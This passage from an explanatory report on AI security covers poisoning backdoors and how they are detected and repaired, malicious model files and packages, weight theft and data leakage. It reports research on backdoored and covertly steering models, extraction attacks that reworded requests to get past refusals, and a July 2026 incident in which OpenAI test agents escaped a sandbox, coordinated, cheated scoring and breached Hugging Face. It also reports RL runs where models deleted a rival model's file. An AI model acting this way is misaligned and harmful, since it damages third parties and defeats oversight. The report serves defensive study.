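However, the attack requires a large share of the dataset to be poisoned. Draganov and colleagues poisoned the whole dataset by default, and when they diluted it, success depended on the poisoned share. A set of 5,000 examples with 2,000 poisoned worked about as well as one of 10,000 with 4,000 poisoned. Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that triggered backdoors need a near-constant number of poisoned examples. Someone who posts on forums could hardly supply 40% of a developer's fine-tuning data, but a company that sells ready-made training sets could. Checking the provenance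 of such a dataset can reveal a risk that filtering cannot, because the grounds for suspicion are who produced it and how.

Rewriting the data has produced better results against cruder poison. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) describes a method in which a program finds known harmless examples similar to each training example, and a language model uses them to rewrite that training example. The developer then fine-tunes only on the rewritten data. Across five kinds of backdoor and four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the average attack success rate fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. Rewriting without the harmless examples lowered it to 40.2%, and a rival method that screens the model's output word by word as it answers lowered it to 49.0%.

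In a timing test on the largest model, rewriting raised the total running time by 38.5%, from 4.68 to 6.48 minutes, while the word-by-word screening raised it more than sevenfold. Models fine-tuned on a rewritten version of an ordinary dataset scored no worse, on average, across seven standard tests. Still, an attacker could use a backdoor that works 30.7% of the time. The added time is also modest only because the datasets were small, and a developer would have to rewrite 155 million documents to do the same in pretraining.

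The two results are compatible. Halloran and Bhatt worked with backdoors that made models comply with harmful requests, so the rewriting model had harmful material to remove, whereas a correct temperature conversion contains none. They did not test their method on poison without harmful content, and the uneven results of paraphrasing give reason to doubt that it would work reliably there.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

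Ordinary capability tests miss a backdoor because their questions don't contain the trigger, and adding another million such questions doesn't change that.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, compared roughly 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to matching clean models. For every type of attack, average accuracy on four standard tests stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models' average. Scores on one test, which measures truthfulness, moved by up to 10% after some attacks, and Hughes and colleagues suggest using such shifts as a warning sign. Detecting a shift requires a clean version of the same model, which someone who downloads a model rarely has.

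Even a test that includes the trigger can miss the problem if it checks only the visible answer. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned on pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair were identical, except that the poisoned copy had a 2026 date in its background instructions and ended with an extra tool call that sent data out. The user gets the same reply either way, so a tester would have to set a 2026 date and inspect the agent's actions.

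The next step is to try out possible triggers. Hughes and colleagues assumed a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean reference model. They tested about 24,000 random vocabulary items plus the real trigger on about 150 prompts each, then ranked them by how often they set off the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. These results overstate a defender's chances, because the researchers had put the real trigger on the list. The test also covered only single-item triggers, and two-item triggers drawn from the same vocabulary would give about 576 million candidates. Three automated searches that started without a list never found the planted trigger and produced general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

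### Looking inside the finished model

TrojAI, which began in 2020, ran competitions in which research teams tried to tell poisoned models from clean ones. Two approaches did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models with many known clean and poisoned examples for comparison. In very large models, the anomalies become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspected behaviour to an input that would cause it. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the more successful approach, particularly as models grew, though it takes far more computing.

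Both suffered from false positives, partly because clean models have flaws that resemble backdoors. An image classifier trained mostly on pictures of cows on grass may rely on the grass to identify a cow, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut like a planted backdoor. The report calls these flaws "natural" trojans. Detecting one reveals a real weakness but doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

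The scores also depended on how strong the planted backdoors were. In a language-model round that admitted only backdoors with a success rate above 95%, four teams' best detectors separated poisoned from clean models perfectly. When the evaluators tried these detectors on a dozen models with weaker backdoors, some did far worse, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had hardly affected the scores. Weak backdoors matter because an attacker who can reach many users may be content with one that works only occasionally. The programme did not evaluate frontier models with more than seven billion parameters, and its report describes the security of today's largest language models as an unsolved problem.

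Microsoft has since released a scanner that avoids guessing and is intended for models with public weights (*Detecting backdoored language models at scale*, 2026). It first gets the model to reproduce memorised text, which may include the poisoned examples, then scores suspicious fragments by whether they cause the internal patterns typical of a trigger (The Hacker News, 2026). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. That is encouraging, but the sample of clean models is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Microsoft's scanner may also miss triggers that vary with context.

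A search for a hidden trigger can help even if it doesn't find the exact wording. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model that repeats a hateful sentence when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top suggestions were phrases about deployment. None of them set off the behaviour, but they would help an investigator narrow the search.

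Audits that rely on conversation alone have done much worse. Lamerton and Roger trained models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts on behalf of one politician, but only when the user's messages showed extreme views that would favour that politician. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations designed to trigger it. Auditors then used five techniques, including asking direct questions and writing the first words of the model's answer, and collected 30 answers per technique from each model. Without the politician's name, they found nothing, even when they knew which kind of user activated the behaviour. When they knew the name but not the kind of user, direct questions exposed the behaviour in 10% to 17% of answers. Lamerton and Roger tested only methods that don't look at the weights, and suspect that access to them would help.

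Draganov and colleagues had more success detecting the plain version of their attack. Using direct questions, a judging model reported a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned model, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean model. The questions worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

### What repair costs

A developer who finds or strongly suspects a backdoor can train the model further, alter its internals, go back to an earlier saved version (a checkpoint), or retrain it from scratch.

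Further training takes by far the least compute of the possible repairs. Souly and colleagues needed 2,000 well-chosen examples to make one backdoor almost completely ineffective. Even at 500 tokens each, those examples total a million tokens, while a full training run on 260 billion tokens uses 260,000 times as much text. But the backdoor may only be dormant, as Sanderson and colleagues found when later poisoning revived one.

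More targeted methods try to remove the parts of the model that carry the behaviour. Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, and the success rate of backdoors that switch off refusals fell from about 21% to 10%. The repair was incomplete and did substantial damage, since the models lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers were harder to remove. When the researchers deleted 90% of the heads, those backdoors worked more often than before, although the models had lost nearly all their knowledge.

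*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German after a trigger. Turning off selected internal features suppressed the switch, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response. The researchers knew the trigger, which gave them a direct way to find the features and check the repair.

How much training a rollback can save depends on when the poison entered. If it came in with post-training data, the developer can return to the pretrained checkpoint and repeat only the later stages. The bank can do the same with its fine-tuning on customer transcripts if it kept the copy it licensed. If the poison is scattered through pretraining, rollback saves almost nothing. When *n* poisoned documents fall at random positions in a run of *D* tokens, the first one comes on average after *D*/(*n* + 1) tokens. With 250 documents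 and 260 billion tokens, that is about 1 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the way through, so a checkpoint from before the first poisoned document would preserve very little of the training.

Full retraining is the surest way to remove a backdoor, but only if the developer cleans the data first. Retraining on the same corpus would plant the backdoor again.

| Repair | Work involved | What the developer needs to know | Remaining doubt |
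|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | Often hundreds or thousands of examples | Roughly what the planted behaviour is | The backdoor may be dormant |
| Altering the model's internals | Little computing, but the model may lose ability | Preferably the trigger | Other parts of the model may carry the behaviour |
| Rollback | Every training step after the checkpoint | When the first poison entered | Small, if the date is right and the later data is clean |
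| Full retraining | The whole training run | Which data to leave out | Undetected poison in the new dataset |

### Can a poisoned model never be repaired?

Backdoors can sometimes be removed from a model, although people often say they never can, usually citing 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training. Halloran and Bhatt make the milder claim that nobody yet knows how to remove backdoors effectively from deployed models. Further training on clean data has nearly eliminated several backdoors, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a specialised form of training that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. Retraining a model from scratch on clean data avoids the need for removal, because the new model has no backdoor.

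Reese and colleagues conclude that repairs can reduce the threat, but that defenders cannot be certain a repaired model is clean. If the trigger is known, a developer can test the repaired model thousands of times and estimate how often it still works. If the trigger is unknown, a good result shows only that the model is safe on the inputs tested. That uncertainty is tolerable for a model that drafts marketing copy, but much less so for one that runs commands on company servers.

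The bank, though, can do little to repair a corrupted base model. It cannot retrain the model, and an earlier release from the same developer may share the same pretraining. The bank can switch to a model with a different origin and, until then, restrict what the assistant is allowed to do.

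## How can the software, people and machines that build a model be compromised?

An attacker can corrupt a model, or break into the machines that build it, without planting any text in the training data. The attacker can get in through the model files engineers download, the third-party packages they install or the passwords they hold to the training servers. Most of these attacks also threaten ordinary software, so developers can reuse some existing defences.

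### Model files that run code when opened

Developers share a model by saving it to a file that someone else loads. Many use pickle, the Python programming language's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a short program that Python runs to rebuild the model. Its instructions normally call functions that rebuild tables of numbers, but they can call almost any function on the computer, so an attacker can write a file that runs operating-system commands. These commands run while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model, and have the same permissions as the person who opened the file. If an engineer at the bank loads the file on a server that can read customer accounts, the attacker can read them too.

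Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, released one safer format, SafeTensors, in 2022. It stores only the weights, so the file contains no instructions to run. It doesn't show whether the weights themselves are sound, so a model saved in SafeTensors can still have a backdoor.

*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The earlier figure covers both old and new repositories, so newer models seem to use pickle less often, but engineers still download the old ones. In March 2025, repositories that offered only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month.

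Counts of dangerous files on the site vary far more. *Models Are Codes*, an academic study, and the security companies JFrog and Protect AI, which both sell scanning products, give figures that imply very different rates:

| Source | What it counted | Count | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Models Are Codes* (2024) | Malicious models | 91 | 705,000 models | 0.013% |
| JFrog (2026) | Malicious models detected in 2025 | 495 | 1.4 million models published in 2025 | 0.035% |
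| Qin and colleagues | Pickle files that Hugging Face's scan labelled unsafe | 21 | 8,859 files with a scan result | 0.24% |
| Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) | Models with an unsafe or suspicious finding | 51,700 | 1.41 million repositories | 3.7% |

The highest share is nearly 300 times the lowest, mainly because the sources counted different things. A scanner may flag a file as suspicious for using a function that could do harm, even if the file uses it legitimately. Qin and colleagues classed all 21 "unsafe" files as benign when they compared scanners. They found that PickleScan, the scanner Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 benign files, or 25.1%.

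The base-rate problem applies to these scanners too. If malicious files are as rare as JFrog's count implies, 100,000 files would include about 35 malicious ones, and PickleScan would raise about 25,000 false alarms. Qin and colleagues' scanner, which examines how a file uses each function, has a false-alarm rate of 0.7% and would raise about 700. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark, but attackers can design new files to evade it.

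Another defence is a loader that runs only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, now uses one by default. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories contained a model this loader would refuse to load, and that some library maintainers had switched it off so that their users' models would work. Their own tool works out which functions each library needs. It blocked all 84 malicious models in their tests but loaded only 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. This improves on PyTorch's loader, but users whose harmless models are blocked would still have a reason to turn it off.

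### Three hours in March 2026

AI projects also depend on software packages, which programmers download from public registries such as PyPI, the main Python registry. In March 2026 attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a PyPI package that lets a program use many companies' language models. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) links the attack to a campaign that began on 19 March with the compromise of Trivy, a tool that checks software for known flaws. Many projects run such tools automatically, on systems that also hold the passwords for publishing new releases. According to Trend Micro, a criminal group called TeamPCP used compromised scanners and build systems to gain wider access and publish tampered packages.

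By 24 March the group had stolen a PyPI token, a kind of password that let it publish new versions of LiteLLM. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the attackers published a malicious version at 10:39 UTC and another 13 minutes later. Code in the later version could run whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. Researchers at the company FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48 because a mistake in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until their system crashed. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:38, about three hours after the first upload, according to NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*.

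The code looked for cloud data, keys for logging in to servers, and access to the clusters of machines that run companies' software. According to VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials*, LiteLLM's developers warned that any system that had installed or run the two versions might have exposed its credentials. A key stolen from a company that trains models might give attackers access to its training data, its weights or the account it uses to publish them. Reviewing LiteLLM's source code would not have revealed the attack, because the attackers had changed only the packaged version. The quick discovery was partly luck, since code without that mistake could have collected passwords for much longer.

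The number of malicious packages in an attack is a poor measure of the damage. JFrog reports that the s1ngularity attack of 2025 used only eight packages but leaked 83,000 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, while another campaign published about 80,000 packages that did users no direct harm. The s1ngularity attackers got in through an automatic job that ran whenever an outsider proposed a change to the project's code. The job had the project's permissions and copied the proposal's title straight into a command, so an attacker could take control of the job with a carefully written title. Prompt injection exploits a similar failure to separate text from commands.

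### What AI projects report

AI developers discuss software problems far more often than attacks on models or data. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) used a trained classifier to find 312,868 security discussions on Hugging Face and GitHub, then read a sample of 753 and recorded each issue and proposed solution.

| Theme | Issues recorded | Solutions recorded |
|---|---|---|
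| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| Outside tools and services | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The largest group of software issues, with 325 entries, is compatibility problems, such as a program crashing because it doesn't recognise a file type. Many of these are quality problems rather than security problems. Without them, software still accounts for 52% of the issues, compared with 20% for models and data together. Unsafe loading of files such as pickles came up 85 times, and data integrity problems 29 times.

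These figures show how developers spend their time, but they are a poor guide to risk because people report what they notice, and a crash is much easier to notice than a backdoor. The lack of solutions is better evidence of a security gap. Developers who find a vulnerable package can usually upgrade or replace it, but Nguyen and colleagues found that those with a problem in the model itself often work around it, for example by changing the prompt.

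### Insiders and stolen weights

Insiders can tamper with a model without stealing a password, because their jobs already give them access. An engineer working on a training run could change the program that filters the data, the rule that assigns rewards or a saved copy of the weights. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. The company denied that its commercial products were affected and said reports of losses in the tens of millions of dollars were exaggerated.

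Tampering of this kind can be hard to prove because nobody knows exactly which weights a training run should produce. A second engineer can often rebuild ordinary software from the same source code and check that the two copies match. A large training run is too expensive to repeat, and small differences in the order of calculations can lead to different weights even without interference.

An insider can also copy the weights. A thief can then run the model without the developer's monitoring, train away its refusals and practise attacks on it. Two well-known leaks didn't require a break-in. In March 2023 someone posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed copy of one of its models.

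The research organisation RAND produced the most widely used scale for protection against theft. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues describe 38 ways to steal weights and define five security levels by the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
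| SL2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime group or insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top state agency on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

In 2024 the RAND team considered SL5 out of reach for any developer without government help. Later statements suggest that leading companies were around SL2 or SL3 in 2025. *AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo and colleagues, placed its fictional leading company at SL2. A month later Anthropic introduced stronger protections that it said were meant to stop most attackers, including criminal groups. It excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that target the company specifically, so the protections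 fall slightly short of RAND's definition of SL3. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 recommends SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These are company goals and outside estimates, not test results, so actual protection could be better or worse. Some laws now require developers of the largest models to protect their weights.

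### Attacks that start in a test or a training run

In July 2026, two OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure and another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI was measuring how well the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off some safeguards to see their full abilities and ran the tests in a sandbox, an environment meant to have no connection to the internet or the company's other systems.

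METR, an AI safety research organisation, investigated the incident separately, and Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* summarises both accounts. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face. Many thought their tasks were impossible and looked for ways to cheat the scoring. They hadn't set out to attack the company. There had been warning signs in May, when agents started leaving notes for one another during training runs. By the end of that month, some agents had reached the internet.

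The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained full control of at least one and copied four private code repositories. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that Hugging Face warned the breach had exposed internal datasets and user credentials. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI said its own products and customer data were not affected.

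The incident weakens a common argument for concentrating on deployment, that a model can't hurt anyone until it has users, because Hugging Face was harmed even though it had no part in the test. The conditions were unusual, since OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and was testing them on hacking. The incident didn't involve stolen weights or a corrupted model, but a deliberate attacker with the same access might also have tried to alter files that other developers download.

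A model can also take harmful actions during training. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning on programming problems in *The Missing Half*. In this kind of training, a model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the model earns a reward if the program passes its tests. Because the computer runs whatever the model writes, a correct solution can also delete a file. The researchers added one of 108 background texts to ordinary programming tasks. A third of the texts told the model to do something harmful, a third hinted at it, and a third only described a situation. In one situation, a developer complains that another team's new model will make his work worthless. The model being trained may then write a program that solves the problem correctly and also deletes the rival model's file.

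Given only a situation, Llama 3.1 8B did something harmful in 74.4% of training runs, compared with 3.3% to 29.2% for the other seven models. A run counted as harmful if the model did something harmful even once, so these figures are not the share of answers that were harmful. For two models, the rate rose from 3.3% to 84.2% and from 5.8% to 69.2% when they had to search a folder for their task and found the same background text in a file there. This suggests that training an agent carries more risk than training a model that only answers questions.

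The choice of reward also mattered. In one case, where the background text told the model to leak data, rewarding only correct programs made harmful answers rarer over time, though they didn't disappear. Adding a reward for following instructions made harmful answers more common. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested small models and few cases, and they expect such behaviour to be sporadic in current practice because it needs particular conditions. OpenAI's tests used much more capable models and no planted story about a rival, but in both settings a machine ran code that the model had produced. Zhang and colleagues also found that some sandboxes allow network and file access by default, and that several open-source training projects don't use a sandbox at all.

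### Old defences and new ones

Developers can borrow most of their defences from ordinary software security, although some need adapting for models.

| Defence | What it does | Ordinary or new |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Shows who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since | Ordinary for packages, newer for models |
| Build record | Links a finished file to the code, data and machines that produced it | Ordinary for software, new for training runs |
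| Bill of materials | Lists a system's components, so that a team can find out whether a newly discovered flaw affects it | Ordinary for packages, new for datasets and models |
| Isolated environment | Keeps code away from the internet, passwords and other systems | Ordinary, but an AI agent may actively look for a way out |
| Access limits | Restrict who can reach the weights and how much data can leave | Ordinary, but the size of the weights makes limits on outgoing data more useful |
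| Separation of duties | Requires a second person to approve an important change | Ordinary |

The attack on Ultralytics, a popular package for image recognition, shows how much protection signatures and build records provide. In December 2024 attackers published versions that secretly used victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Developers noticed that the package on PyPI didn't match the project's source code and warned one another on GitHub. PyPI's analysis describes two waves. In the first, the attackers got their code into the project's official build process, so the record of where the package came from was genuine even though the package was malicious. In the second, they used an old access token to upload packages directly, without such a record. An automatic check for a valid build record would have stopped only the second wave. It might also have stopped the LiteLLM attack, in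 which the attackers bypassed the source code and used a stolen token.

A full build record for a model would also have to cover the training data, the settings and every later stage of training. It could show that someone had swapped a file or skipped an approved step but, like a hash, would miss poison that was already in the data. Bills of materials for AI are even less developed. Nguyen and colleagues say they are at an early stage in covering security information, and suggest that they list where the data came from, how the developer processed it and the model's known weaknesses.

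Isolation works best when the failure of one control doesn't disable the others. OpenAI concludes in its report that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an attack must be independent, and it has promised stricter network restrictions, more isolated test environments and closer monitoring. For a developer that trains agents, this means treating the model as a possible intruder on the developer's own machines, which ordinary software testing rarely requires.

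Limits on outgoing data are effective against theft because weights are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits:

at 10 gigabits per second: 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes

at 10 megabits per second: 8,000,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 800,000 seconds, or about 9 days

With the lower limit, the developer has days to notice the theft. A thief could shorten the transfer by compressing the weights, or avoid the network by carrying a disk out, so the developer also needs to control physical access to the machines. The same limit would do little to protect passwords, which take a fraction of a second to send.

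A deployer such as the bank can use cheaper measures. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, recommend checking signatures, turning on safe loading and testing downloaded models in an isolated environment. They also warn that the Keras library may fall back on older, unsafe code when it opens an old model file, so updating the library isn't enough. The bank could convert pickle files to SafeTensors on a machine that holds no passwords, and wait a few days before installing new versions of packages. Waiting one day would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM. Waiting also delays security fixes, so the bank would need an exception for urgent ones.

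## How do generative AI systems leak data?

A generative AI system can reveal private data in its answers because the model memorised it in training or because the surrounding software put it in the model's input. Data can also leak without the model answering, through a poorly protected store of conversations or an outside service that employees use for work. The bank's assistant could leak data in all of these ways. Its model may have memorised a stranger's phone number, its search function may fetch the wrong customer's statement, and its logs contain every question customers have asked.

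### Why models memorise

*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, which concerns a model's weights, from extraction, which concerns its output. A model may have memorised a passage that nobody has managed to extract. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test for both, which uses a sequence of 100 tokens from the training data. Researchers give the model the first 50 tokens and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. A match of 50 tokens, or about 37 words, is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A match of six or seven words shows little, because common phrases such as "I look forward to hearing from you" can be that long.

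Training adjusts a model's weights slightly after each piece of text to make that text easier to predict. Later training partly undoes the effect of a passage that occurs once, but a passage that occurs hundreds of times is reinforced each time. Kandpal and colleagues reported in 2022 that a sequence occurring ten times in the training data appeared in model output about 1,000 times as often as one occurring once. Larger models have more room to store details that no general pattern would predict, such as the digits of a phone number. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which extraction of training data rose consistently with both model size and repetition.

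### What researchers have extracted

In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training data word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using only its ordinary output. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, as *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) recounts. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues also extracted training data from ChatGPT, although chatbots had seemed safer because they answer questions instead of continuing a text. The researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, and it eventually produced unrelated passages from its training data, the longest slightly over 4,000 characters.

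*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. The researchers gave each model the opening words of a novel, asked it to continue the text exactly, then kept asking for more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers randomly changed the spelling and capitalization of the request until one version worked. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table shows their best runs for the first Harry Potter novel.

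| Model | Share of the novel recovered | Altered requests needed | Cost of the requests to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so these figures don't rank the models by safety. Most of the team's other runs recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the team had mainly picked novels that another model had memorised heavily. A novel published after the models' training yielded nothing, as expected. Refusals gave only partial protection. GPT-4.1, for example, stopped after the first chapter but sometimes accepted a request it had refused earlier.

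The results may not carry over to newer models. Google's *VaultGemma* report (2025) found detectable memorisation in every ordinary version of its Gemma models, but the rates fell over time as Google changed its training methods. Claims of much greater memorisation need checking. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. Cooper, who also worked on the four-model study, argues that this figure is invalid because it counted matches as short as five words, collected over 100 attempts per excerpt, from prompts that contained detailed plot summaries. The paper also reported unbroken passages of hundreds of words, which Cooper accepts as real extraction.

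Models' recall of famous novels is also a poor guide to whether they leak personal data, because many copies of a bestseller circulate online, whereas a customer's address may appear once. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, retested reported leaks of personal data in 32 languages. If a prompt contains someone's name and employer, a model can often guess the email address without having memorised it. When the researchers removed such clues, success rates fell substantially, and they concluded that clues explain the earlier results better than memorisation does. *Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026), however, called leakage a real risk after finding many birthdays, email addresses and home addresses in C4, a public training dataset, and questioning Llama 3.2 about such details. The presence of an address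 in the data shows only that a model could have memorised it. A correct guess can still harm the person, but deleting their address from the training data wouldn't prevent the guess.

### Was a record in the training data?

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, without necessarily recovering any of its text. Revealing that a record was included can be harmful by itself. If a bank trained a model only on customers who had fallen behind on a loan, proof that someone's record was in the dataset would reveal that they had fallen behind. Most attacks measure how well the model predicts a text and treat unusually good prediction as a sign that the text was in the training data.

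To test an attack fairly, researchers need two sets of text that differ only in whether the model trained on them. Many have instead compared older web pages with pages written after the model's training, so an attack can score well by detecting when the text was written. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) showed this by running a leading attack on two sets of Wikipedia text, neither of which the model had trained on. The attack still told them apart because one was newer. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found strong differences of this kind in six datasets with a simple word-counting program, without using a language model.

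Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a fairer test from OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They matched training texts and unseen texts for quality, date and vocabulary as far as the data allowed, and removed supposedly unseen texts that overlapped heavily with the training data. A word-counting program could no longer tell the two sets apart. They then ran 18 attacks and measured each by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. The best average AUC was 0.68. When they deliberately mismatched the sets, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42, enough to make a useless attack look excellent.

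The attacks did best on curated maths problems. They improved with model size up to 13 billion parameters, but not from 13 billion to 32 billion. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests three reasons they are weak on pretraining data: the datasets are huge, the model is usually trained on each text only once, and texts outside the training data often resemble texts in it. These findings give the bank little reassurance about its own fine-tuning, which may repeat a small dataset several times.

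Weak attacks are also poor evidence that a company used someone's data. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can know an attack's false-alarm rate without a proper sample of what it would report if the model had not trained on the text. One way for a publisher to get such a sample is to generate many random strings, put one on its website and later check whether the model assigns that string a higher probability than the unpublished ones.

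### A poisoned model that reveals other people's questions

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, September 2026) showed that an attacker who contributes training examples can make a model reveal what other people contributed, rather than relying on whatever it happens to have memorised. The attacker submits ordinary maths questions with their answers, along with examples in which a user asks for a question on a topic, such as matrices, and receives one of those maths questions. The model learns to respond to such requests with questions from its training data, including other people's. Once it is trained, the attacker asks it for questions on about 400 topics, about 100 times each on average.

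On one maths dataset of 5,040 clean examples, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, reproduced 0.04% of the questions almost word for word. Fine-tuning without poisoned examples raised this to 2.38%, and fine-tuning with 50 poisoned examples raised it to 8.84%. If the percentages apply to the whole dataset, that is about 2, 120 and 446 questions. The effect of poisoning varied widely across the four models and two datasets. For one model and dataset, 100 poisoned examples raised the rate only from 1.19% to 1.28%.

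The best filter caught only 39% of the poisoned examples, and most of the others caught none, because each example looks like normal training material. In this case an attack on the training pipeline causes a data leak, so the developer has to screen contributions and limit what the model stores from them.

The leaked items were maths and coding questions. The training also taught the models to predict users' questions, a step many developers leave out. Omitting it reduced the leakage, though poisoning still increased it in most cases. The bank should take the result seriously because it fine-tunes on customer chats, and anyone who opens an account can add to them. Furukawa and Oprea also tested an attacker who could only chat with a model, not submit answers. The rate for Qwen2.5-14B was then 3.49%, much closer to the 2.38% without an attack.

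### Retrieved documents and stored memories

A system can leak documents that its model was never trained on. A search function often runs under its own account, which can read everything in the collection. If the software doesn't check who is asking, a customer's question about a complaint may retrieve another customer's complaint. Telling the model to keep such documents secret is weak protection, because their text is already in its input and a prompt injection could extract it. Chen and colleagues warn that attackers may also recover sensitive information from embeddings, the lists of numbers that a search system uses to compare documents by meaning. The bank therefore has to protect the search index as carefully as the documents.

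Memories raise a similar problem, because a customer's illness or salary that an assistant has stored may be in its input during an unrelated task. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused direct requests. The researchers then asked harmless questions and trained a separate program to find traces of the number in the answers. For four-digit secrets, the program recovered the full number 82% of the time from Claude Opus 4.6 and 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but did no better than chance with two of the eight models.

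A model probably leaks a number it has to protect because it avoids that number, and the avoidance forms a pattern. On Claude Opus 4.6, a longer confidentiality instruction increased the leakage. The program identified 5% of individual digits after a one-line instruction and 64% after a detailed policy, compared with 10% for guessing.

These are best-case figures for an attacker who knows the secret's length and can practise on the same model. The results for realistic memories were weaker. The researchers' program detected 64% of true details about users, such as a health condition, from Claude Opus 4.6's routine answers, but it also wrongly flagged about 32% of false ones, so an attacker couldn't rely on any single guess. The bank can avoid the problem for passwords and account numbers by keeping them out of the model's input and letting ordinary software use them when a task requires it.

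### Exposed logs and databases

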